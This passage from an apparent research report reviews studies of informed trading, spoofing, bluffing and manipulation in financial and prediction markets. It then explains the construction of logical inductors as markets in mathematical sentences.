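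Clark-Joseph argues that the small orders were tests. The direction of the next aggressive order in this market is easy to predict, because about three quarters go the same way as the one before. It is much harder to predict whether a run of purchases will move the price. A firm can find out by buying a few contracts and watching the order book. If sellers replace those contracts, the coming purchases will probably have little effect on the price, and the firm does nothing more. If sellers withdraw, the firm places a large buy order and waits for the price to rise.

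Everyone can see what happens after a firm places a small test order, but only the firm knows its reason for doing so. If sellers then withdraw, other traders don't know whether the sellers were reacting to the order or whether some news prompted both the order and the withdrawal. The firm can rule out the second explanation because it knows that no news prompted its order. This advantage comes from knowing its own reasons and doesn't require insight into anyone else's.

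The data fit this explanation. The response to a firm's own small orders helped to explain its profits on later, larger ones, even after accounting for the response to small orders in general, but did little to explain other traders' profits. The measured effect was tiny. For tests of ten contracts or fewer, the extra gains it explained covered only 4.5 percent of the losses on the tests. That figure leaves out the bad trades that a test helps a firm avoid. Clark-Joseph simulated a strategy that counted them, and the gains were about 15 percent larger than the losses. However, that strategy used test orders from all eight firms, which no single firm could have identified.

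A firm can do all this with a price model that takes in changes in the order book. Unusually, the firm has to pay to produce some of the data.

Nicholas Hirschey's *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (2021) deals more directly with forecasts of other people's orders. It uses Nasdaq data to compare fast traders' aggressive orders with what other investors did next. The fast traders tended to buy before other investors bought and to sell before they sold, and quicker reactions to news did not explain this. The pattern was consistently stronger for some firms than for others, which suggests skill. Those firms were forecasting behaviour, but they could have done so using only a statistical pattern in the order flow.

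Large institutions are a natural target because they split a big order into many small ones and may take hours to complete it. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, found that high-frequency traders at first trade against such orders, selling while the institution buys. Later they change sides and buy alongside the best-informed institutions. According to FindKnowDo's summary of the research, *Study Considers Effect of High-Frequency Trading on Large Institutional Orders*, the data came from four institutions trading Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013, and the high-frequency traders changed sides when an order lasted more than a few hours. The institutions' trading costs were lower while the high-frequency traders were still trading against them.

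How long an order lasts could be enough to reveal that it is informed. Suppose half of all large orders are informed, and that half of the informed orders but only a tenth of the others are still running after three hours. An order still running then has a five-in-six chance of being informed. A firm could learn this from past orders, so a behaviour model would be enough. Van Kervel and Menkveld interpret the institutions' trading as a compromise between making more money from what they know and reducing the risk that fast traders will detect them.

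Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu call this kind of trading back-running. In *Back-Running* (2020), they add to Kyle's model a trader who knows nothing about the share's value but gets a signal of what the insider has already ordered. With the numbers used earlier, a back-runner who learned that the insider had bought 200 shares could divide by 10 and conclude that the share was worth 20 more than p₀.

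An insider can protect itself by adding random purchases and sales to its orders. If these had a standard deviation of 50 shares, an order for 200 shares would imply an average mispricing of 16 instead of 20. The random trades would cost the insider 125 on average, a quarter of its expected profit from the round. Yang and Zhu show that insiders should randomize unless the back-runner's signal is very poor. The back-runner still needs only a rule for turning orders into values. The insider has more use for a goal model, since randomizing wastes money unless somebody is trying to profit from its orders. But an insider without one could still discover by trial and error that its later trades went better when it randomized.

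On Polymarket, informed traders can also hide by opening new accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six newly created accounts that bought contracts for as little as ten cents in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024 and made about $1.2 million. A back-runner who copied only accounts with good records would have missed them, but one who watched for sudden buying by new accounts might have noticed them. That back-runner could narrow the search to contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, since *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5 percent of documented insider cases involve such contracts.

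### Orders meant to mislead

People who learn from orders are vulnerable to insincere ones. A spoofer places orders it intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated a market with two kinds of ordinary traders to see whether spoofing would drive out those who read the order book.

One kind of trader ignored other traders' waiting orders, except sometimes to accept the best price on offer. These traders estimated a share's value from their own information and asked for a random profit margin. The other kind, here called learners, used recent orders to estimate the chance that an offer at a given price would succeed, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. They did not model the traders who placed those orders. For example, a learner who thinks a share is worth 100 might see a 70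 percent chance of buying it at 95 and an 85 percent chance at 97. The expected gains are 3.50 and 2.55, so the learner bids 95.

The spoofer kept 200 buy orders just below the best bid, where they would never trade, and moved them whenever the best bid changed. Unfilled bids lower the learner's estimate of the chance that a low bid will trade. If its estimates fell to 40 percent for a bid of 95 and 80 percent for a bid of 97, it would now bid 97.

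Wang and colleagues let traders choose from seven strategies that ignored the order book and four that learned from it, then looked for mixtures of strategies that were in equilibrium. The table gives the percentage of learners in each equilibrium they found.

| Swings in share value | Error in traders' own information | 28 traders, no spoofing | 28 traders, spoofing | 65 traders, no spoofing | 65 traders, spoofing |
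|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 88 or 98 | 78 | 71, 73 or 95 | 70 |
| Low | Medium | 100 | 91 | 79 or 83 | 80 |
| Low | High | 100 | 87 | 94 | 74 or 80 |
| Medium | Low | 0 or 58 | 0 | 57 | 41 or 50 |
| Medium | Medium | 0, 43 or 62 | 0, 24 or 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Medium | High | 100 | 81 | 86 | 75 or 76 |
| High | Low | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 or 29 |
| High | Medium | 0 | 0 | 32 or 37 | 0 |
| High | High | 87 | 97 | 89 | 71 |

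Learning from other people's orders is most profitable when traders' own information is poor, because the orders then add more to it. It is less profitable when the share's value swings a lot and old orders soon go out of date. In most of the equilibria with learners, some traders still ignored the order book and did just as well, so selection would not have made everybody a learner.

Learners also tended to make the market work better. With 28 traders, small swings in value and accurate private information, the traders together gained about 18,200 out of a possible 18,389. When Wang and colleagues removed the learning strategies, the total fell to 16,929.

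Before anyone had adjusted to the spoofer, traders in the 28-trader markets who learned from the order book lost a combined 184 on average, while those who ignored it gained 19. The spoofer gained surprisingly little, since a simple strategy of buying low and selling high made 206 on average with spoofing and 202 without it. Once traders could change strategy, learning from the order book usually became less common but survived in most of the markets, so traders who misread some orders can still do better than traders who read none.

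Wang and colleagues also tried a learner that skipped orders at the second-best price, where the spoofer's orders were likely to be. Without spoofing, it did about as well as the ordinary learner, and it was harder to fool. Its designers understood what a spoofer wants, but the program only had an instruction to skip one line of the order book. It could not foresee that a spoofer who knew about the instruction might put its orders somewhere else.

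These percentages depend on the eleven strategies available, and reading the order book was free in the simulations. A realistic charge would presumably leave fewer learners. The danger from spoofing also varies with the market. In a separate simulation in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), larger spoof orders did more harm to traders who read the order book, up to a limit. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Liquidity* that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in markets with plenty of genuine orders. Thinly traded prediction markets would therefore be more vulnerable, and manipulators there may also want to influence public opinion.

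### Finding informed traders in a prediction market

In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022), Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues used Kyle's idea to look for informed traders on Almanis, a site where 2,770 people forecast political, economic and other events between December 2015 and May 2017. Participants traded with points and shared about £70,000 in prizes. The market maker was a formula that set prices from the number of contracts sold and treated orders from informed and uninformed traders alike. The operator could accept this because the formula limited the operator's loss on a yes-or-no question to about 104 points.

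An informed trader in Kyle's model buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. Nobody running a real prediction market knows the right price, so Bossaerts and colleagues estimated each trader's belief from the price at which that trader last stopped trading. A trader who bought until the price reached 70 cents, and still thinks 70 is right, should push the price up if it later falls to 60 and down if it rises to 80. For each trader in each market, the researchers regressed the price change that the trader caused on the gap between the current price and the trader's previous stopping point. They classed traders with a clearly negative slope as price-sensitive.

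On average, about 7 percent of the traders in a market were price-sensitive. To see whether these traders improved prices, Bossaerts and colleagues calculated how often a price from a market that resolved "yes" was higher than a price from one that resolved "no". This figure is 50 percent for random prices and 100 percent for prices that perfectly separate the two outcomes. Price-sensitive traders raised it by 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on how many people were trading. The other traders had little effect in the smallest markets and lowered it by 1.9 points in the largest. The same contrast appeared in markets from four projects where scientists bet on whether experiments would replicate.

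Bossaerts and colleagues used a goal model to decide what to look for, assuming that traders have beliefs and want to profit from them. The resulting regression needs only a record of trades, but it can't show that a price-sensitive trader knows anything about the event. A program would pass the test if it always pushed the price back to where its own last trade had left it, and it would improve prices whenever noise traders had moved them.

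Passing the test in one market is also a weak predictor of passing it in the next. The trader who passed most often on Almanis passed in 64 markets and failed in 42. Almanis covered subjects ranging from epidemics to economic statistics, and few people know about all of them. In the replication markets, where all the questions concerned one field, treating anyone who passed once as informed in every market separated the two groups more clearly. Someone hoping to profit by following informed traders would therefore need to know which subjects each of them understands, and a record of their past trades by subject could show this.

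## Bluffing and manipulation in prediction markets

Kyle's insider faces a market maker who learns from orders. Many prediction markets instead use a fixed formula, as Almanis did. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, builds such a formula from a scoring rule, which pays forecasters more the higher the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In a market scoring rule, anyone can replace the current forecast at any time. They collect the score of the new forecast and pay the score of the old one, so they earn money if they improve the forecast and lose money if they make it worse.

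In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability from p to r receives b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is $100, the price is 50 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 60 percent.

| Trader moves price to | If event happens | If it doesn't | Trader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | +$9.53 | −$10.54 | +$1.50 |
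| 60 | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$2.01 |
| 70 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | −$0.24 |

A trader who believes the chance is q and trades only once maximizes expected profit by moving the price to q. If the price is 50 and the trader believes the chance is 60%, they buy contracts until the price reaches 60, which takes about 40 contracts and costs $22.31. Successive traders' payments cancel out, so the market's sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last. Starting from 50, the sponsor pays at most $69.31, however many people trade.

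The trader should still use earlier prices as evidence about the event, but has no reason to think about what anyone will do next.

### Trading a second time

A trader who can trade again later has a reason to mislead other traders. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) study a game in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Each has one private piece of evidence, and the logarithmic rule sets the payments. Alice has nothing to gain from lying on her last turn, so the final price reflects both pieces of evidence. Their total profit is therefore fixed, and Alice earns more when Bob earns less.

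Whether Alice should be honest on her first turn depends on how her evidence is related to Bob's. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and Alice and Bob each have a clue that is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that the clues are independent given the outcome, meaning that once you know whether the event will happen, learning one clue doesn't help you predict the other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market on whether a manufacturer used good materials, in which each trader is a customer who knows whether their own product broke in its first month.

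If Alice's clue points to "yes", she trades honestly by moving the price from 50 to 80, for an expected profit of $19.27. If she moves it to 20 instead and Bob fully believes her, she expects to lose $63.90 on that trade and make $56.04 by correcting the price later, for a net loss of $7.86. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium with evidence of this kind, provided that every clue is informative and different clues imply different probabilities.

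Suppose Alice and Bob each see the toss of a separate fair coin, and the contract pays if both coins land heads. The coins are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as people's votes might be in an election. If Bob learns that Alice has heads, his own coin decides the outcome, whereas learning her clue in the first example made his clue less valuable. If both traders are honest and each trades once, Alice would therefore rather trade second here and first in the earlier example.

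| | Average profit from trading first | Average profit from trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Two clues about one event | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| Two coins that must both land heads | $21.58 | $34.66 |

Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium in games like the coin game. They work out a bluffing equilibrium for a restricted version, in which Alice must either trade honestly on her first turn or act as if she had heads. The price starts at 25. If she has tails, she knows the contract is worthless, and she can make $28.77 at once by pushing the price to zero. She can also bluff by raising it to 50, which costs her $40.55. If Bob has tails too, he pushes the price to zero and she does not recover the money. If he has heads, he raises the price further, and she makes a profit by pushing it down to zero.

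In equilibrium, Alice bluffs one time in three when she has tails, so Bob raises the price only to 75 when he has heads. After a bluff, Alice makes $138.63 by correcting the price, but she gets that chance only half the time, so a bluff nets $28.77 on average, the same as honesty. When she has heads, she also gains from Bob's caution, because he leaves her to raise the price from 75 to 100. Her overall average profit is $28.77, compared with $21.58 if everybody were honest, and the extra profit comes at Bob's expense.

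This profit comes from knowing about another trader, but a behaviour model is enough. Alice needs to know only how far Bob raises the price after she does, which she could learn from past rounds. A bluff would earn her about $75 if he went to 90 and about $5 if he stopped at 60. A behaviour model is enough for Bob too. He could tally past rounds and find that both coins are heads in three quarters of those where Alice raises the price and he has heads.

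Market selection would not fill the market with bluffers either. Against a Bob who stops at 75, an Alice who never bluffs earns as much as one who does. But if bluffers disappeared, a Bob who kept a tally would become more trusting, and bluffing would be profitable again.

### When the price still reaches the truth

Bluffing can keep traders' information out of the price for a long time. Chen and colleagues show that when traders have independent evidence and there is no fixed last round, no equilibrium is certain to reveal all their information after a finite number of trades. They suggest shrinking the payments in later rounds to make waiting to correct a bluff less profitable.

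*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) gives a condition under which a contract eventually reaches the right price even when traders act strategically. One contract that fails the condition pays a dollar if two fair coins match. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, so together they know what the contract is worth. But each alone values it at 50 cents, whatever their own coin shows. If the price is 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, and the price stays there.

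Ostrovsky calls a contract non-separable if such a trap exists. This means that, for some assignment of probabilities to the possible situations, every trader expects the contract to be worth the same amount v whatever they have seen, even though v is wrong in at least one situation that could occur. All other contracts are separable, including any contract that pays in just one situation, such as the one on two heads, and a contract on a majority vote in which each trader knows one vote.

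Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable contract converges to what the traders' pooled information implies. This holds in every equilibrium, both under market scoring rules and in a version of Kyle's model, as long as traders get an unlimited number of turns before the deadline. The proof for scoring rules uses a hypothetical outsider who sees every trade and knows everyone's strategy. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the outsider was still unsure of the contract's value, separability implies that some trader could expect a profit from moving the price, and that this profit would not shrink to zero. In equilibrium, no trader would keep passing up such a profit.

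The theorem covers traders who bluff as well as those who don't, but it assumes that all of them understand one another's strategies. It also depends on exactly what they know, because small changes in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point this out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, and find that nearly all contracts reach the right price if traders can buy more information cheaply enough. In the matching-coins market, with b at $100, a look at the other coin would be worth $69.31 to either trader. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can also fail to reach the right price when traders have only vague probabilities and dislike that vagueness. The market maker's opening price can then influence the final price, an effect they also observed in an experiment.

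### Traders who want a price

Unlike Alice, who bluffs to make money, a manipulator is willing to lose money to get the price they want, like the supporters who bought Buchanan contracts in 1996.

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory market in which some traders had an incentive to distort the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade, and the market stayed about as accurate as it was without manipulators. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that manipulators should make prices more accurate, because they are in effect noise traders and the money they lose attracts people who have information.

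The earlier example of Kyle's model shows how this could work. A single insider expects a profit of 500 a round. Suppose it costs 300 to find out what the share is worth. Two insiders would compete and make about 236 each, so only one trader pays for the information. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the noise, two insiders can expect about 471 each, so a second trader pays too. A third would not, because with three insiders each would expect only 289. The price now leaves a third of the variance in the share's value unexplained, instead of half.

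That argument requires the others to know roughly what the manipulator is doing. If the market maker knows that the manipulator buys 150 shares on average, it can subtract 150 from the order flow before setting the price. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that Hanson and Oprea's model assumes this knowledge. A long record of orders and outcomes could supply it, since the manipulator's average purchase would show up as a constant in the market maker's regression. But a manipulator who appears once, before one election, leaves no such record. The best clue may then be that somebody badly wants a high price, so this is one of the better cases for a goal model.

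Huang and Shoham analyze a market scoring rule with a manipulator who trades first and cares only about the final price. In their example, an assistant professor up for tenure wants to raise the price of a contract on how often other researchers will cite her paper. The next trader ignores her if he knows she is manipulating. If he suspects nothing, the professor does best to trade as if she had the strongest possible evidence.

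A suspicious trader is harder to fool. Suppose the trader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of facing a manipulator, and that an honest trader would have near-certain evidence only once in a thousand cases. If the trader expects manipulators always to claim near-certainty, there is less than a 1 percent chance that a jump to a near-certain price is honest. The professor would do better to claim strong but less conclusive evidence. In equilibrium she chooses at random among the few strongest claims. To work out which claims are credible, she needs to know how often honest traders make each one and how suspicious the next trader is.

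### Random bets on 817 markets

The random-trade experiment on Manifold mentioned earlier comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi either raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or did nothing. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The effects were still visible after 60 days. Other traders had undone part of each shock, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Prices recovered more fully in busy markets and in markets where another site offered a contract on the same question. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

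In an earlier experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. Bettors there had seen many similar races and may have broadly agreed on what the odds should be. Manifold's users had less to compare a price with. If a trader's own estimate is 50 and they think the price reflects nine times as much evidence, they will revise their estimate to 54.5 after seeing a price of 55, and then push the price back by only half a point. This response is sensible if the price is usually informative, but it also keeps a manipulated price in place.

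Traders also earn very little by correcting small errors. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, moving a price from 55 back to a true value of 50 earns an average of 50 cents. Correcting a 20-point error earns $8.72, about 17 times as much. Manifold uses a different formula, but the reward for fixing a small error shrinks in much the same way. The results for 5-point shocks are therefore weak evidence about large ones, as Rasooly and Rozzi recognise. They suspect that their shocks lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible.

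Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated larger distortions in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Their traders bet on an election while receiving noisy signals of public opinion, and one or more "whales", traders with far more money than the rest, consistently misjudged a candidate's chances. The whales temporarily moved the price in proportion to both their share of the money and the size of their mistake. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other traders followed the price or were slow to revise their beliefs. A typical trader in the model gave 30 percent weight to its old belief each period, so less than 3 percent of an old error remained after three periods. With a weight of 90 percent, 73 percent would remain.

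The simulated traders correct the price by comparing it with their own signals, without knowing that a whale exists. On a real platform, it can be hard to tell who is a manipulator. Smart and colleagues cite a French trader whose $45 million in bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024. The bets paid off when Trump won. The same orders could have come from someone who wanted to influence voters or someone who thought the price was too low.

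### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each account's profits. Kalshi publishes its trades without identifying the accounts. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* summarises a study of Polymarket accounts by Gomez-Cram and three colleagues, in which the skilled 3 percent of accounts and the market makers, another 0.1 percent, together took more than 30 percent of the profits.

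The Wall Street Journal's figure of 67 percent for the top 0.1 percent of accounts is higher because it counts the biggest winners, some of whom were lucky. According to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*, only 12 percent of the top earners were in the skilled group, and about 60 percent of the "lucky winners" lost money on another sample of events.

*Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority* uses a sign-randomization test to identify skill. The test keeps the markets and sizes of an account's trades but decides by coin toss whether each one was a purchase or a sale. Repeating this many times shows what profits luck alone would produce, and an account counts as skilled if its real profit is higher than nearly all of them. LeCompte reports that 44 percent of the skilled accounts were still skilled in a separate sample. If they had passed the first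 time by luck, we would expect a figure closer to 3 percent. Some accounts do seem to be skilled, although Jia and Sun's warning still applies to any such test that treats bets on the same news as independent.

It is less clear what the skilled accounts are skilled at. Someone who sells at 50 before a misleading poll and buys back at 42 can pass this test just as easily as someone who knows who will win. The skilled accounts' trades predicted both later price movements and final outcomes, but knowledge of events would be enough to produce both results, because prices tend to move towards the outcome as news comes out. The Jerusalem Post reports that these traders also tend to be the first to react to new information. That could mean they understand the news better, know how others will respond to it, or just have faster software.

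The researchers flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders because they opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. These accounts seem to be a purer case of trading on knowledge about events. They moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as the skilled traders did, but they were active in too few events to explain the accuracy of the whole market. Market makers rely much less on such knowledge, since they can profit without a view on any event.

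A sharper test would use the account records to score every trade twice, once against the price a day later and once against the final outcome. In the example with the misleading poll, the sale at 50 gains 8 cents by the first measure and loses an average of 10 cents by the second, because the contract was worth 60. The owner of an account with hundreds of trades like that would be making their money from other traders' reactions. The test still couldn't show whether the owner understood those traders or had only noticed that prices fall after bad polls.

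## Logical inductors: what traders see and who predicts whom

A logical inductor is an idealised market in mathematical sentences. Its definition specifies exactly what each trader can see, whereas trading records from Polymarket don't show what a trader there understands about the others. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced logical inductors in *Logical Induction* (2016) to answer the question of what probability someone should give to a mathematical claim that they haven't yet proved or refuted. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a recent survey for mathematicians, still presents them as one answer.

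Until somebody computes the 87,653rd digit of π, 10 percent seems a sensible probability that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory rules that out. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and anyone who is certain of those rules must be certain of everything that follows from them.

In the market, a share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability assigned to the sentence that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. If the prices are good, theorems become expensive long before the process lists them.

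The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit them. (A polynomial-time trader's computing steps on day n grow no faster than some fixed power of n.) A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. To value its holdings, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, its proof appears on day 100, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader could lose at most $49.50, the amount it has spent by day 99, and after that it gains 50 cents a day without end.

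Some sentences are never proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would price provability rather than truth. Valuing shares by the outcomes that remain possible avoids this. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, and a theorem then shows that at least one of the two is true. The trader paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which sentence is true.

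### What a trader sees

A trader is a program that receives the day number n and writes, in polynomial time, an order of the form

T_n = ξ₁(φ₁ − p₁) + … + ξ_k(φ_k − p_k).

Here φ₁ is a share in the first sentence, p₁ is its price on day n, and ξ₁ is the number of shares to buy, which is negative for a sale. Each ξ is a formula that can use the price of any sentence on any day up to and including day n. It combines these prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a restricted form of division. Such formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order.

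One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples is a trader that compares the price of a sentence with that of its double negation, which is true in exactly the same cases. If the sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share in the first and sells a tenth of a share in the second, for a certain profit of one cent. The profit comes from the price difference, so the trader needs no model of other traders or of whether the sentence is true.

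The definition gives a trader the price history but not the other traders' programs, orders or holdings. It also removes one reason a trader might need that information. Kyle's insider has to choose a quantity before the market maker sets a price, and so has to estimate how far the order will move it. A trader in a logical inductor submits a schedule that gives a quantity for every possible price, so it can avoid buying at too high a price without forecasting today's price or its own effect on that price. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that the schedule can also make demand for one sentence depend on the prices of others.

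### Who anticipates the orders

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from two main programs, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

TradingFirm works through a list that contains every polynomial-time trader, adding one trader a day. It runs each trader with a budget of $1, again with a budget of $2, and so on. A subroutine called Budgeter shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left, and blocks the trader once its past trades could have lost the whole budget. TradingFirm then weights the k-th trader's orders under budget b by 1/2^(k+b) and adds the weighted orders into one. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2, but if any trader on the list had unlimited gains, so would the firm.

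MarketMaker receives this combined order and looks for prices at which it can't make money. In a simplified market with one sentence, suppose one trader demands 10(0.7 − p) shares at price p and another demands 5(0.4 − p). Together they demand

10(0.7 − p) + 5(0.4 − p) = 9 − 15p,

which is zero when p is 0.6. At that price the first trader buys one share and the second sells one. If a third trader wanted ten shares at any price, total demand would still be positive at a dollar. MarketMaker would then set the price at a dollar, where a buyer can't profit even if the sentence is true.

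With many sentences, each trader's demand for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so it isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule that adds the net demand for each sentence to its price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders' combined order can buy only at a dollar and sell only at zero, so it can't gain. Traders' formulas must be continuous for the theorem to apply. If a trader bought ten shares below 50 cents and sold ten at 50 cents or above, no price would bring its demand to zero.

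The theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but applying the rule repeatedly may not find them. In the example with two traders, a starting price of 0.5 leads to 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on forever. On day n, MarketMaker instead tries one list of fractional prices after another until the combined order could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out. It can do this before anyone trades because it can compute what the order would be at any prices.

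| Program | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | The day number, and prices to put into its formulas | A schedule of orders |
| TradingFirm | All the traders' programs, past prices and the published theorems | One combined schedule |
| MarketMaker | The combined schedule and past prices | Today's prices |

So the program that sets the prices is the one that predicts the traders. It doesn't need a theory of what they believe or want, and it can't tell them apart, because it receives only their combined schedule. In this report's terms, it has a behaviour model, which is unusually good because it is the schedule itself.

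MarketMaker also sets prices without using any mathematical knowledge, and its guarantee covers even outcomes that the published theorems have ruled out. That knowledge enters through the traders' programs and through Budgeter, which uses the theorems to determine which traders could be broke. Unlike Kyle's market maker, MarketMaker doesn't treat a large purchase as evidence that the share is worth more. Prices become accurate because traders who are wrong run out of money and because prices must adjust to keep any trader from winning forever.

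### What a trader could gain by modelling the others

The construction allows traders to model one another but doesn't require it. Its list of traders includes every polynomial-time program, and some of those programs contain copies of others. In several proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader, which runs a long series of other traders' programs and places a scaled version of all their orders. It checks which of their investments are already certain to make a profit, and limits new investments until enough of the old ones are safe, but it doesn't try to outguess the other traders.

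A trader could also use a copy of a rival's program to forecast prices. Suppose a badly designed trader sells shares in a certain kind of true sentence on even-numbered days, which pushes the price from 90 cents down to 80. A trader with a copy of that program could predict the drop on day 1 and wait until day 2 to buy. A trader that only compared past prices on odd and even days could detect the pattern a little later. Neither could profit from the difference without limit, since both run in polynomial time and can keep their risks small.

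The construction gives a number for the limit. Suppose the third trader on the list never risks as much as $4. With a budget of $4 its weight is 1/128, so the firm's profit is at least 1/128 of this trader's profit, minus $2. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total profit below $1, because its daily allowances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than that. The trader's total profit must therefore stay below 3 × 128, or $384, whether it studies numbers, prices or its rivals.

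Resale profits have a limit too. If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this, so every price must eventually settle. The trader needs only a price model with two numbers, one for when to buy and one for when to sell. It doesn't have to predict when the next swing will come or who will cause it.

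These limits take effect only in the long run. If the prices on the first million days were replaced with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable rule can be used to calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of a dollar. A trader that models its rivals may therefore do well for a very long time before it loses its advantage.

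Traders in this market also lose no money by computing more, as long as they stay within polynomial time, so simulating a rival in detail puts a trader at no disadvantage to one that follows a simple rule. The only handicap is a late place on the list. If a price rule came tenth and a program that simulated its rivals came thirtieth, the program would start with about a millionth of the rule's weight at the same budget. Someone has to choose the order of the list, though longer programs would usually come later.

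### The same prices without the same traders

In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argues that any logical inductor's prices are also the prices of some market in which all polynomial-time traders take part.

His proof adds one more trader, who takes the other side of every order. In the earlier example, suppose a logical inductor's price is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The two traders together want to buy 1.5 shares at that price, so the extra trader sells them 1.5 and the market clears. The extra trader could clear the market at any prices until it ran out of money. It loses whatever the others gain, so it would eventually run out if they could exploit the prices. If they can't, its losses have a limit, and a large enough starting budget covers them. The argument also works for infinitely many traders if their combined budget is finite.

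A comment on Wentworth's post points out that Garrabrant and colleagues' market has nobody on the other side of TradingFirm's orders. The extra trader fills that gap with a strategy that is the exact reverse of everyone else's combined. It therefore contains a model of the other traders, but only because the proof defines it that way, and it doesn't use the model to make money.

Wentworth cautions that the result concerns prices, not how a program produces them. A program with no traders inside could produce the same prices as one that simulates them all. We therefore can't conclude from a logical inductor's prices that it contains traders, let alone traders that model each other.

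Garrabrant and colleagues suggest several variations on their market, including one where traders get prices from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions. A later variant, bounded oracle induction, develops this idea with a reflective oracle, which can answer whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals that number, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions much as continuity does in the original market.

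Traders in this variant can query the oracle only about the market's probabilities, including today's. If a trader queries it about anything else, such as a rival's program, the market cancels that trader's trade for the day. A trader could still simulate a rival without the oracle, but only within its own time limit.

The variant also makes it hard to say what a trader believes. Each trader spreads a dollar over the possible outcomes, and its return is the amount it put on the actual outcome divided by the market's probability for that outcome. Suppose the market gives two outcomes 50 percent each and a trader thinks the first has a 60 percent chance. To maximise its expected return, the trader should put the whole dollar on the first outcome, for an average return of $1.20. Reading that bet as a belief would suggest the trader was certain. The market can use the bet directly, but a goal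 model of the trader would have to infer the belief behind it.

### Inductors that play games

Two logical inductors that play a game might need to forecast each other, although the traders inside an inductor don't. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers players that meet repeatedly. Each player has its own prices for the possible outcomes of the next round and chooses the move with the highest expected payoff at those prices.

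The post argues that players of similar strength approach a correlated equilibrium, in which their moves may be linked, as when drivers obey a traffic light, but no player could gain by always swapping one particular move for another. The argument is adapted from a 1997 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. It relies on logical inductors being calibrated, meaning that when one repeatedly forecasts 80 percent, about 80 percent of those forecasts come true.

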